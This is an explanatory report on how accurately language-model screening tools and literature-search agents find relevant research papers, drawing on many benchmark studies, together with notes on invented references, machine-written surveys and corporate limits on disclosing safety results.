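Suppose there are 100 safety-relevant results. Fifty are in papers, 20 are only in system cards, blogs or forum posts, and companies never publish the other 30. These invented numbers illustrate how much each kind of improvement could achieve.

| Search method | Results found |
|---|---|
| Papers only, 80% recall | 40 |
| Papers only, 100% recall | 50 |
| Papers and other published sources, 80% recall | 56 |
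| Papers and other published sources, 100% recall | 70 |

In this example, adding the other sources would find 16 more results, compared with 10 from perfecting the search for papers. In general, adding the other sources helps more whenever er > p(1 − r), where p is the number of results in papers, e is the number published only elsewhere, and r is the tool's recall. Neither change can recover the 30 unpublished results.

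If those 30 were far more important than the rest, reading more would help little. That seems plausible for anyone who wants to know how companies train their best models. It is less plausible for someone studying how AI agents misbehave, because the ROME incident was public and people still missed it.

A useful index would cover system cards, company blogs and forums, and would search full texts as well as titles. Building it requires no technical breakthrough, and the gaps in both counts arose because particular places were not searched. The need for it may also be growing, since arXiv's new submission limit and stricter rule on position papers could push more safety work onto blogs and forums.

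### Who could release the rest

Only people with access to a company's work can disclose what it has not published, and companies also restrict what these people can say. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November 2026, DeepMind employees in London objected to contracts that limited what they could tell the public about AI. The contracts restricted their criticism of the company for life. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google said it does not apply the restriction to former employees and has changed the contracts of new ones. The employees want it to change the old contracts as well.

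Outside evaluators are another possible source. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for them to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed editorial independence days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes two people who said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators working inside them could take trade secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

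Companies reasonably fear exposing trade secrets, but they can't always protect them without also hiding risks. Someone with knowledge of past evaluations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging how dangerous its model is, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, a description of how a company trained a model could help a competitor copy the model and a safety researcher work out why it misbehaves.

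## How accurate automated screening is where it has been tested

For published results, the main risk of automated screening is that the software discards relevant papers. The tools found more relevant papers than pairs of people did in the best tests, but missed most of the relevant papers in the worst.

### Active learning

Active learning is the older of the two main methods. A person labels a few papers as relevant or irrelevant, and a simple statistical model learns which words distinguish the two groups. The model then ranks the unread papers by likely relevance. The person reads and labels papers from the top of the list, and the model re-ranks the rest using the new labels. If this works, nearly all the relevant papers come up early and the person can stop long before the end. In *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, Li, He and colleagues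 (2026) credit two such tools, Abstrackr and ASReview, with saving a lot of work while still finding most of the relevant papers.

Li and colleagues also point out that the method depends on how representative the labels are. If the first few relevant papers are all of one kind, the tool may rank a different kind near the bottom. Garrison (2026) had ASReview's software and GPT-5 rank abstracts for various Cochrane reviews. Some studies that the reviews had included did not rank highly, so a person would still have had to read every abstract.

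The person also needs a rule for when to stop. A simple one is to stop after a run of irrelevant papers, say 50, but such a run is weak evidence that few relevant papers remain. Suppose 5,000 papers are unread, 1% of them are relevant, and the ranking among them is no better than chance. The probability that the next 50 are all irrelevant is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the person would probably stop with 50 relevant papers still unread.

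Checking a random sample of the unread papers is safer. If 300 randomly chosen papers include no relevant ones, the person can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unread papers are relevant, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Whether that is good enough depends on how many relevant papers the person has already found. Missing 50 matters little after finding 1,000, but it means missing half of the total after finding only 50.

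### Screening by a language model

A language model can screen papers without any labelled examples. The reviewer writes down what makes a paper relevant or irrelevant, and a program sends the model these criteria with each paper's title and abstract, one paper at a time. The model returns a verdict, often with a short reason, and people then read only the papers it selected. The model screens every paper, so there is no stopping rule, but the reviewer still has to check some of the rejected papers to estimate how many relevant ones it missed.

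Some systems ask the model for a separate verdict on each criterion and combine the verdicts with a fixed rule, such as selecting a paper only if it meets every inclusion criterion and no exclusion criterion. This makes mistakes easier to trace, but one wrong verdict can discard a relevant paper. If the model judged six criteria independently and got each right 95% of the time, the system would select only 74% of relevant papers. The real loss seems to be smaller. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2026), in *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?*, found that combining separate verdicts was only slightly worse than asking for one overall decision.

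Language models usually beat conventional text classifiers. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of the two on five software engineering datasets. GPT-3.5, a 2023 model, missed between 10.5% and 26.2% of the relevant papers, while the best conventional classifier for each dataset missed between 25.3% and 67.3%. These classifiers learned from a fixed set of labels, so the comparison did not directly test language models against active learning.

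### How many relevant papers people find

People miss relevant papers too. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2024) cites formal tests in which one trained person screening abstracts found 87% of relevant studies and two people found 97%. If a pair keeps every paper that either person selects, and their misses are independent, they should find about 98% (1 − 0.13²). The measured 97% is close to this, which suggests that two people mostly miss different papers.

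People scored much lower in other tests. Sanghera and colleagues had three researchers repeat the screening for published medical reviews, and the best one found 77.5% of the relevant papers. The three were not specialists in the subjects and were applying criteria written by others. So whether a tool beats people depends a great deal on who took part in the test.

A tool that replaces people has to meet a stricter standard. Sandner, Fontana and colleagues report in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Literature Screening* that Cochrane requires 99% recall from such a tool, while some researchers accept 95%. They compared 14 approaches, mostly using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Several passed 95%, but none consistently reached 99%, which a typical pair of human screeners would also fail to reach.

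### The strongest results

The most impressive results come from otto-SR, a system that uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (2025), among other models. Its developers had not released it to the public as of 2026, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* describes a test of otto-SR on 32,357 papers from five reviews. The test treated the decisions the original reviewers made after reading the full texts as the correct answers. otto-SR had 96.7% recall and 97.9% specificity. Pairs of graduate-level researchers had 81.7% recall and 98.1% specificity, so they missed more than five times as many relevant papers, with about the same rate of false alarms.

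However, those pairs had much lower recall than the 97% that Sanghera and colleagues cite for two people. Compared with pairs that reached 97%, otto-SR would have had no advantage in recall, though it would still have been far faster.

The developers then had otto-SR redo and update the main analyses of twelve Cochrane reviews, starting from 146,276 papers. Two people reviewed every disagreement with the original reviews. otto-SR found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the originals, and the median number of eligible studies it wrongly excluded per review was zero. After people checked its output, two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost its significance. In a May 2026 conference abstract, Cao, who leads the project, called the performance "superhuman" and reported that the work took two days, compared with about 12 work-years by hand.

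This is the best evidence that automated screening can find studies that experts missed and that those studies can matter. But some of the 50 extra studies may have come out after the original searches, because otto-SR was also updating the reviews. Otto-SR also made a few errors that the median does not show. The reported interquartile range of 0 to 0.25 implies that it wrongly excluded at least one study in about a quarter of the reviews.

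Sanghera and colleagues tested six models from 2024 or earlier on all 23 reviews in a 2023 issue of the Cochrane Library. They began with 800 papers: the roughly 270 relevant papers from all the reviews, plus 23 irrelevant ones from each. They tried one prompt that gave only the title and five that gave the abstract with increasingly strong encouragement to include papers. More encouragement raised recall and lowered precision. GPT-3.5 found every relevant paper when the prompt strongly encouraged inclusion.

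They then chose a prompt for each of five models and ran the models on all 119,691 papers. Recall ranged from 75.6% to 100%, but precision fell to between 0.4% and 9.6%. At 0.4% precision, a person would have to read 250 selected abstracts for each relevant one.

Precision fell in the larger trial because all the added papers were irrelevant. The trial was also not a new test of recall, because its relevant papers were the same ones Sanghera and colleagues had used to choose the prompts.

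They also tried combining two screeners and keeping any paper that either one selected. In the small trial, 60 model pairs and six model-person pairs found every relevant paper, with precision of up to 45.8%. On the full set, the precision of model pairs ranged from 0.3% to 13.9%. Combining models can therefore protect recall, but it still produces many false alarms when relevant papers are rare.

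### How much the prompt matters

Adam, Abosabie and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses*, tested each of 515 prompts with three models on four medical reviews, once with titles and once with abstracts, for a total of 12,360 runs. Average recall was 83.6%, with a standard deviation of 17.0 percentage points. The models discarded only about 39% of the irrelevant papers.

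The worst prompt averaged 35.6% recall and the best 98.8%. Prompts that included the review's criteria gave a better balance of precision and recall, but short prompts with little information gave higher recall, probably because they gave the models fewer grounds for excluding papers. The prompts with the best balance found only 72.2% of the relevant papers.

These averages understate what a careful user could achieve, because Adam and colleagues deliberately included prompts that contained almost no information about the review, and they used two Llama 3 models and a Mistral model, all from 2024. The spread still shows that two reasonable-looking prompts can give very different results, so it is risky to trust one without testing it.

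### The cost of choosing by accuracy

Madeyski and colleagues' most striking example of misleading accuracy comes from a software engineering review with 9,695 papers, 515 of them relevant. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, had the highest accuracy of the nine models tested (94.4%) but missed 63.3% of the relevant papers.

The ranking is very different if each missed paper again costs as much as ten false alarms:

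| Model or rule | Relevant papers missed | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 326 | 213 | 94.4% | 3,473 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 226 | 331 | 94.3% | 2,591 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 1,743 | 81.7% | 2,043 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 10 | 7,598 | 21.5% | 7,698 |
| Discard everything | 515 | 0 | 94.7% | 5,150 |
| Select everything | 0 | 9,180 | 5.3% | 9,180 |

GPT-4o has the lowest cost. It would leave people with 2,228 papers to read, 23% of the total, but it missed only 5.8% of the relevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would leave them with only 402.

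GPT-4o missed 196 fewer papers than GPT-4.1 mini but raised 1,412 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed paper is at least 7.2 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed paper is more than about 248 times as bad, it would be better to read every abstract than to use any of these models as the only filter. At a minute per abstract, 248 false alarms take about four hours to read, so this applies to anyone who would spend longer than that to avoid missing one important paper.

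High recall on one review also doesn't guarantee high recall on the next. On another review in the same test set, GPT-4.1 mini was 97.5% accurate but missed 80% of the relevant papers.

### Tests of newer models

Two tests of 2026 models came to very different conclusions. Huotala and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a sample of 1,726 papers from SESR-Eval, the same collection of 24 software engineering reviews. They compared them with seven older models using the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). If TP and FP are the relevant and irrelevant papers that a model selects, and FN and TN are the relevant and irrelevant papers that it discards, then

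MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

On a scale where random guessing scores about 0 and a perfect screener scores 1, the average rose only from 0.347 for the older models to 0.365 for the newer ones. Scores varied more between reviews than between models. Huotala and colleagues concluded that language models were not ready to replace people.

The sample is small for judging screening accuracy on individual reviews. One review contributes 139 papers, of which about 1% are relevant, so its score depends on one or two papers. MCC also gives equal weight to missing a relevant paper and including an irrelevant one, so a newer model could miss fewer relevant papers without scoring much better.

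Li and colleagues reported much better results in November 2026. They tested 11 models on three materials science topics, each with 200–440 papers labelled by experts. Seven models had a balanced accuracy (the average of recall and specificity) above 0.90 on every topic. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best, scored 0.96 for machine learning in concrete research, 0.98 for the movement of water and ions through tiny pores, and 0.94 for materials for extracting lithium.

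Their other scores for GPT-5.6 Sol imply recall of about 94%, 98% and 88% on these topics. The last figure is the least certain because relevant papers on lithium extraction were rare. When GPT-5.6 Sol later screened all 2,533 papers on that topic, it selected only 15. If the labelled set contained a similar number of relevant papers, missing one or two would lower recall to about 88%.

Screening 10,000 papers would take GPT-5.6 Sol about three and a half minutes and cost $41. A person reading two abstracts a minute would need 83 hours.

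The two tests used different measures, which could explain some of the gap. A model with 95% recall and 95% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 0.95 no matter how rare relevant papers are. Its MCC would be 0.80 if 12% of papers were relevant, as in SESR-Eval overall, but 0.38 if 1% were. Several of the software engineering reviews have very few relevant papers, so a low MCC does not always mean low recall. But a model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol was in materials science would still have had an average MCC well above 0.365.

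The criteria probably matter more. Li and colleagues wrote criteria for their own topics, and experts applied those criteria when labelling the papers. SESR-Eval takes its criteria and labels from 24 teams, and Huotala and colleagues found that some of the criteria can't be judged from a title and abstract. They rewrote unclear criteria for seven of the reviews, but this improved recall only slightly.

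Using several models also helps less than one might expect. Huotala and colleagues found that the models they compared agreed on most decisions (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Models that were usually right would also agree often, but these models had modest scores, so shared mistakes probably explain a large part of the agreement. Two people seem to miss mostly different papers.

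A more expensive model isn't always safer either. Shin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of Large Language Models for Screening of Systematic Reviews*, tested three 2025 models on 165 papers from a review of antibiotics in joint replacement. They ran each model twice, three weeks apart, and averaged the results:

| Model | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.4% | 80.6% | 82.1% |
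| GPT-5 Pro | 57.7% | 99% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.1% | 96.1% | 88.2% |

GPT-5 Pro was the most accurate but missed 42% of the papers that people had selected. GPT-5 found far more of them but was inconsistent, discarding 103 papers in the first run and 126 in the second. Only 26 papers were relevant, so each one changes recall by almost four percentage points, and the large differences between models are more informative than the exact figures.

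### Estimating recall from the discards

In all these tests, people had already judged the papers. Someone screening new papers doesn't have those judgements but can estimate recall by reading a random sample of the discarded papers. Zabaleta and Lin (2026) did this in *SciLitBench* while reviewing research on automated reviewing.

The researchers collected 42,981 papers and labelled 2,000 by hand, finding 52 relevant ones. They then compared ways of combining the votes of several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They chose the combination with the highest precision among those that found every relevant paper in a test set of 1,800 labelled papers. When they applied it to the other 40,981 papers, it selected 4,165, of which 1,767 were relevant, and discarded 36,816. This saved people from reading about 90% of those papers.

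Zabaleta and Lin then read 500 randomly chosen discards and found two relevant papers. They describe this 0.4% error rate as low, which it is as a share of the discards. But there were many discards. If F is the number of relevant papers found, D the number of discards, and m the number of relevant papers in a random sample of n discards, then

recall ≈ F / (F + D · m/n).

At a rate of two in 500, about 147 of the 36,816 papers would be missed (36,816 × 0.004). Recall would then be 1,767 / (1,767 + 147), or about 92%, compared with 100% on the test set.

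The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only two papers. An exact 95% confidence interval for two in 500 runs from about 0.05% to 1.4%:

| | Relevant share of discards | Relevant papers missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit | 0.05% | 18 | 99% |
| Best estimate | 0.4% | 147 | 92% |
| Upper limit | 1.4% | 530 | 77% |

The audit's result therefore fits either an excellent tool or a mediocre one. A larger sample would have narrowed the range. To reach 95% recall, the tool could miss at most 93 relevant papers, about 0.25% of the discards. To be 95% confident that it missed no more than that, someone would have to read roughly 1,200 random discards and find no relevant papers.

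The perfect score on the test set was weaker evidence than it looked. The set contained at most 52 relevant papers, and a tool with a true recall of 93% would find all 52 about 2% of the time. Zabaleta and Lin tried many combinations and picked from those that scored perfectly, so a perfect score by chance was more likely than it would have been for one tool chosen in advance. The 2,000 labelled papers may also have been unusual. Only 2.6% of them were relevant, compared with at least 4.3% of the rest, a difference too large to be chance if the 2,000 were a random sample.

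Tuning a screening tool on a small set of labelled papers can bias the estimate of how many relevant papers it misses. Checking a fresh sample of the papers it discarded gives a less biased estimate, but the sample has to be large if relevant papers are rare.

### Reading full texts

Most of these tests used only titles and abstracts. Results from full texts are good when the question has a definite answer. In *Using a large language model as a third reviewer*, Vivekanantha, Son and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 judge 251 full papers on three topics in orthopaedics. Recall was 100% on one topic and 93.3% on the other two, and each topic cost between $0.84 and $3.29. But the topics had only nine, 15 and 15 eligible studies, so even the confidence interval for the 100% result extends down to 66.4%.

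Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read the full text of papers to find measurements of the density of silicate glass, which papers often report in a table without mentioning them in the abstract. Their system identified 205 papers from one publisher with suitable data, while an earlier search by hand had found 48. But the system first screened titles and abstracts to find papers about silicate glass, so it would have discarded a paper whose abstract didn't suggest the subject.

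Language models do much worse at listing everything a paper reports on an open-ended subject. Zabaleta and Lin had 22 open-weight models extract information from 888 full papers and compared their answers with people's notes. The best model got the publication year right 97% of the time, but the best recall was only 30% for evaluation results and 25% for stated limitations.

The models mostly failed by leaving things out. Some were precise about limitations, and people's notes supported up to 82% of what they extracted, but they achieved this by extracting very little. A reader could easily mistake such a summary for a complete one. The 25% figure applies only to open-weight models such as Llama 3.3 and gpt-oss, because Zabaleta and Lin tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 only on simpler fields such as year and subject. Stronger models may well recover more, but high recall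 in screening isn't evidence that they do.

### Reviews that may be in the training data

A published review lists the studies it includes. If a model's training data contained the review, the model might recognise those studies instead of applying the criteria, and its recall would be lower on a new topic. Most researchers take few precautions against this. Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 papers that tested language models on screening. Nine were prospective, which avoids the problem. Of the other 20, only one reported using reviews published after the model's release.

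Some evidence suggests that good results don't come mainly from models memorizing the reviews they are tested on. GPT-3.5 found every relevant paper in Sanghera and colleagues' small trial, although its training data ended before the 2023 reviews came out. Li and colleagues had experts label papers for their test, so the models are unlikely to have seen the labels. The software engineering reviews in SESR-Eval had been public for years, yet the newer models did poorly on them.

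Adam and colleagues tested models only on reviews published after the models' training data ended. Giving the models a review's title still improved the balance between precision and recall, which suggests that a title helps by describing the topic and not just by identifying a review in the training data. Average recall was lower than in the best tests, but the models were also weaker and many of the prompts were poor, so the lower recall doesn't show how much memorization inflates other results.

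Leakage could still have inflated otto-SR's measured accuracy, because its tests reused published reviews. But leakage can't easily explain how otto-SR found eligible studies that were missing from the original Cochrane reviews, since memorising those reviews would not have led the model to include them.

### Errors in the human labels

A validation study treats human reviewers' decisions as correct, but some are wrong. If a tool finds a relevant paper that the reviewers missed, the study counts it as a false alarm. If the tool and the reviewers both miss a paper, the study doesn't count it, so measured recall is too high. Madeyski and colleagues note the need for better information on how many studies the standard method of two reviewers misses.

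A model's measured recall also depends on whether it is compared with people's decisions at the abstract stage or after they have read the full text. Reviewers often keep a doubtful paper after reading the abstract and reject it after reading the full text. Madeyski and colleagues cite a test of GPT-4 on two software engineering reviews, in which the model discarded 51 papers that people had kept at the abstract stage. People kept only six of these after reading the full texts. The other 45 lowered the model's recall, but losing them did not harm the final reviews.

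Checking disagreements corrects some of these errors. Vivekanantha and colleagues had a senior researcher settle every case where GPT-5 and the two human reviewers differed. In three cases the humans had wrongly included a study, and in one they had missed an eligible study that GPT-5 found. But nobody rechecked the papers on which GPT-5 and the humans agreed. GPT-5 had also already chosen the papers for the full-text stage, so the test left out any study it had wrongly rejected based on its abstract.

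## Whether AI search finds the papers in the first place

Most validation studies start with a list of papers that somebody's search has already found, so their recall figures ignore anything the search missed. A screening tool can't select a paper it never receives. If retrieval finds a share r₁ of the relevant papers, and screening keeps a share r₂ of those, then

total recall = r₁ × r₂.

If the search finds 90% of the relevant papers and screening keeps 95% of those, total recall is 85.5%, and perfect screening would raise it only to 90%. If the search finds 35%, raising screening recall from 95% to 99% adds 1.4 percentage points to total recall.

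### How a literature agent works

A literature agent is a language model that can search for papers, look at the results and search again. It usually starts by turning the question into several short queries. Some go to a keyword index, which finds papers containing the same words but misses those that use different ones. Others go to an index of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. There, a search for "deception" can also find a paper about "lying", but the embedding of a long text loses detail.

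The agent then has to combine several ranked lists. One common method, reciprocal-rank fusion, typically gives a paper 1/(60 + rank) points for each list it appears on. A paper ranked 20th on two lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, and beats a paper that is first on one list but missing from the other (1/61, or about 0.016). Papers that only one kind of search can find are therefore at a disadvantage.

Agents can also follow citations from a promising paper to the works it cites and to later papers that cite it. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* (2026) reports that a system following bibliographies had about ten times the recall of a plain keyword search. That system started with a complete paper on the subject, so the gain would probably be smaller for a new question.

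Finally, the agent ranks what it has found and writes a summary. OpenScholar, a free system from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington, draws on 45 million open-access papers split into 250-word passages. It retrieves the 100 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's, adds results from a keyword search and a web search, and uses a second model to score each passage for relevance (Asai, He and colleagues, *OpenScholar*, 2024). A language model then writes a draft from the best passages, lists up to three improvements, searches again if something is missing, and revises the draft. At the end it checks that every claim that needs a citation has one.

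### Good answers and complete lists

OpenScholar's best-known results are about the quality of its answers. Sixteen scientists compared them with 108 answers by experts, who had needed about an hour for each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answer 51% of the time when it used a small model trained for the purpose, and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They preferred GPT-4o's answer 32% of the time when it worked without the search system, and it invented 78–90% of its citations. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that in the version of the paper that *Nature* published in 2026, OpenScholar's lead was 6.1% over GPT-4o and 5.5% over PaperQA2, a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse. Nature Asia (2026) reports that OpenScholar's developers still say such systems can't fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

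An excellent answer might cite only ten of a hundred relevant papers. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025), in *AstaBench*, tested agents on both kinds of task:

| Task | Best agent | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Find a paper that answers a specific question | Asta Paper Finder | 90.7 |
| Write a long answer with citations | Asta Scholar QA | 87.9 |
| Find the set of papers that fit a description | Asta Paper Finder | 39.7 |

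Many agents did well at writing answers. The commercial tool Elicit scored 85.5 and FutureHouse's Crow scored 81.1, though OpenScholar's small model scored only 58.0. Finding a set of papers was much harder, and the next-best agent not built on Asta Paper Finder scored only 26.4.

The three tasks use different scoring rules, so the scores of 90.7 and 39.7 are only roughly comparable. The 39.7 is an adjusted version of F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it doesn't mean the agent found 39.7% of the papers. Ai2 developed both the test and the winning agents. Still, there is little sign of rapid progress on this task. Rasyn, which develops a rival agent, reported an F1 of 0.382 on the practice questions in August 2026, compared with 0.380 for Asta Paper Finder.

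### How many relevant papers agents find

The most useful recent test for AI researchers is *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which has 1,111 computer science questions, each with five to 200 correct papers. Some are requests for papers on a method, and others are for papers that use a particular dataset or setting, compare two things, or fall within stated limits.

Pan and colleagues first ran complete search systems on all the questions. They then gave several general-purpose models the same two tools, one for searching and one for following citations, and tested the models on 100 questions that researchers had checked and revised.

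| System or model | Questions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | 1,111 | 9.6% |
| Single search by embeddings | 1,111 | 29.3% |
| PaSa (agent) | 1,111 | 30.9% |
| PaperScout (agent) | 1,111 | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with shared tools | 100 | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with shared tools | 100 | 64.8% |

The 100 questions don't seem to have been much easier. PaperScout's small model found 24% of the relevant papers on questions with stated limits, whichever set Pan and colleagues used. GPT-5.6 Sol probably did better because it searched more. It averaged 64 tool calls and about 1,095 candidate papers per question, compared with 32 calls and 419 candidates for Gemini. Its queries were also shorter, averaging three words compared with Gemini's five.

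GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the best models at screening in materials science. But if a screening step kept 95% of the relevant papers the model found here, total recall would still be about 62%.

Its recall was 81.7% on questions about a particular dataset or setting and 40.5% on questions with stated limits. Agents often fail on such questions by searching for what they should exclude. One question was in effect about remote but not local replication, and none of the three complete agents found any of the eight correct papers. Safety researchers often need to exclude things too, for instance when they want cases in which an agent misbehaved without being told to.

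The list of correct papers has errors that could push measured recall either way. Pan and colleagues built it by searching Google, arXiv and Semantic Scholar, following citations, and having language models judge titles and abstracts, so findings that appear only in the body of a paper don't count. If this process missed a relevant paper, an agent isn't penalized for missing it too, so true recall may be lower. But when three experts checked 150 of the papers that the models had rated as full matches, they agreed on only 129, so some of the papers counted as missed were not really relevant.

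Agents did much worse in a test based on published surveys. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gave seven commercial research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys about language models. The best, OpenAI's o3, found 20.9% of the papers that the surveys cited, and the others found between 3% and 15%. In a later test of three newer agents, the best reached 25.1%, mainly by listing more papers.

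These figures probably understate what the agents could find. The surveys cited 53 papers each on average, but o3 appears to have listed roughly 40, so even a perfect list would have had a recall of only about 75%. *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* also points out that survey authors leave out relevant papers and cite some for reasons other than relevance, such as to credit software. The test therefore partly measures how closely an agent's choices match those of a survey's authors. ScholarQuest is better evidence of whether agents can find all the relevant papers on a question, and the best model missed about a third of them on that test.

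### Papers that agents find but never open

Sometimes an agent's search finds the right paper, but the agent ignores it. In *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, Li and Zhao (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna on 540 questions that each describe one arXiv paper. The correct paper appeared in the agent's search results for 476 questions (88%), but the agent answered only 133 correctly (25%). In 277 of its failures, the paper had appeared in the results but the agent never tried to open it. Even when the paper first appeared among the top five results, the agent failed to open it 47% of the time.

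When Li and Zhao told an AI agent to use the whole question as its query, its searches returned the right paper for only 38% of questions. Short keyword queries more than doubled that share, but accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%.

Li and Zhao also tried making the agent look inside at least one unread paper after each search before it could search again or answer. The agent made 27% more attempts to read papers, but the number of questions on which it opened the right one rose only from 191 to 199. Accuracy didn't change, because 60 new wrong answers offset 60 new correct ones.

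The 88% is inflated because about half of the 7,703 full texts in the search index were target papers from the benchmark. A program could reduce the failures after retrieval by passing every result to a screening model that judges each one separately, instead of letting an agent choose which results to look at. Many of the agent's failed searches ended because it had reached a limit on text or turns, which separate judgements would avoid. The gain would be smaller for questions whose answers aren't in the abstract.

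### A preference for famous papers

Language models tend to recommend papers that are already well known. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references suggested by ten models in four fields. The references that existed had a median of 359 to 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the typical paper in these fields.

Leaving out invented references may exaggerate the preference for famous papers, since a model is more likely to get a famous paper's details right. The two models that invented the most references, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.5, also had the lowest median citation counts among their real references. So a model may avoid inventing references partly by sticking to famous papers. But earlier experiments by Algaba and colleagues, described in *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), also found that models favoured highly cited papers, along with recent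 papers, short titles and prestigious venues.

A model that searches doesn't necessarily share this preference for highly cited papers, and readers who came to arXiv from Bing Chat moved towards less-cited ones. But developers can build the preference in. OpenScholar takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword, and it uses citation counts again when it ranks passages. Its embedding search covered papers only up to October 2024, so a week-old paper could be found only through the web search, or through the keyword search if it already had enough citations. KnowMe, the recommender by Chen and colleagues, avoids this problem by relying on authors' reputations, but that favours established authors.

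*SciNet* (2026) suggests that agents also overlook original work. When its researchers asked agents for the most novel or disruptive papers on a topic, the best agents' top 50 results included only 1.5% of the most novel and 4.7% of the most disruptive. However, an agent can't easily tell from a paper's text how disruptive it was, and the usual measure of disruption is disputed. The test is therefore weak evidence about how often agents miss papers relevant to a clearly stated question.

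### Invented references

References to papers that don't exist are becoming more common in published work. According to The Next Web, researchers at Columbia University audited 2.5 million biomedical papers for a study in *The Lancet*. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, roughly ten times the 2023 rate.

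Invented references should have little direct effect on tools that follow citations, at least for now. The audited papers had about 50 references each. If each affected paper in early 2026 had one invented reference, about one reference in 14,000 would be invented. Usually the tool would look for the paper, find no record and move on. It would be worse if the tool matched the reference to a real paper with a similar title, or if the author had cited an invented paper instead of a real, relevant one. In the second case, the tool would have no way to detect that a useful link was missing.

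The rate could be higher in computer science, where authors adopted language models early and many papers appear without peer review. arXiv now bans authors for a year if their paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as invented references or leftover chatbot remarks. After the ban, arXiv will accept their papers only once a peer-reviewed journal has accepted them. The penalty should discourage careless authors, but it won't stop someone who checks that each reference exists without reading it.

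### Machine-written surveys

Surveys matter more than ordinary papers to people who can't read everything, and to agents, which can follow a survey's references to dozens of papers at once. They have become very easy to produce. In *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025) found 10,063 computer science surveys posted to arXiv between 2020 and 2024, with the number rising every year. More than five surveys of one software standard, the Model Context Protocol, appeared within about a month.

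Lin and colleagues say that machine-written surveys copy one another's structure, miss important papers and sometimes cite papers that don't exist. They examined ten recent surveys on one machine learning topic and found that any two shared about 60–70% of their references. They see this overlap as a possible sign of AI authorship, but good surveys of the same topic should also cite many of the same papers, and Lin and colleagues give no comparable figure for older surveys.

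In October 2025, arXiv began requiring peer review for computer science surveys and position papers, saying that many of the surveys were little more than annotated bibliographies, according to The Decoder. arXiv had never officially accepted either type of paper, but its moderators had often let them through.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) tested arXiv's reasoning with two methods of detecting machine-written text. The first estimates the share of machine-written text in a large group of papers from the adjectives they use. After correction for false positives, it put the share in 2025 at 28% for surveys and position papers and 19% for other computer science papers. The second, a commercial detector called Pangram, gave 43% and 23%. Elazar and Antoniak mostly analysed titles and abstracts, so they may have counted some papers whose authors only used a model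 to polish the abstract.

So arXiv was right that the problem is worse among surveys. But there are far more papers of other kinds, and Elazar and Antoniak estimate that these include almost six times as many machine-written papers as the surveys do. The rule therefore doesn't apply to most machine-written papers.

It also affects some subjects much more than others. Surveys and position papers make up 49% of papers in arXiv's Computers and Society category, 16% in artificial intelligence, 6% in machine learning and 2% in computer vision. Elazar and Antoniak mention safety among the topics with a high share. Safety researchers will see fewer bad surveys, but they will have to wait for good ones to pass peer review. The field changes every few months, so some of those surveys will be out of date by the time they pass.

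### Screening everything instead of searching

Another way to avoid missing papers in the search is to skip it and have a model screen the whole database. Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases*, tested this on PubMed, the main index of medical research. The task was to find reports of randomised controlled trials, in which researchers assign treatments to people by chance.

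PubMed had 179,000 records for September 2024, too many for people to check by hand, so Tran and colleagues kept only the 6,377 that matched the word "diabetes". Two people judged every abstract and identified 210 trials. The researchers then compared GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model that read every title and abstract, with Cochrane's standard keyword filter for finding trials.

| Method | Records selected | Trials found | Recall | Specificity |
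|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane's keyword filter | 2,197 | 209 of 210 | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1,080 | 210 of 210 | 100% | 85.9% |

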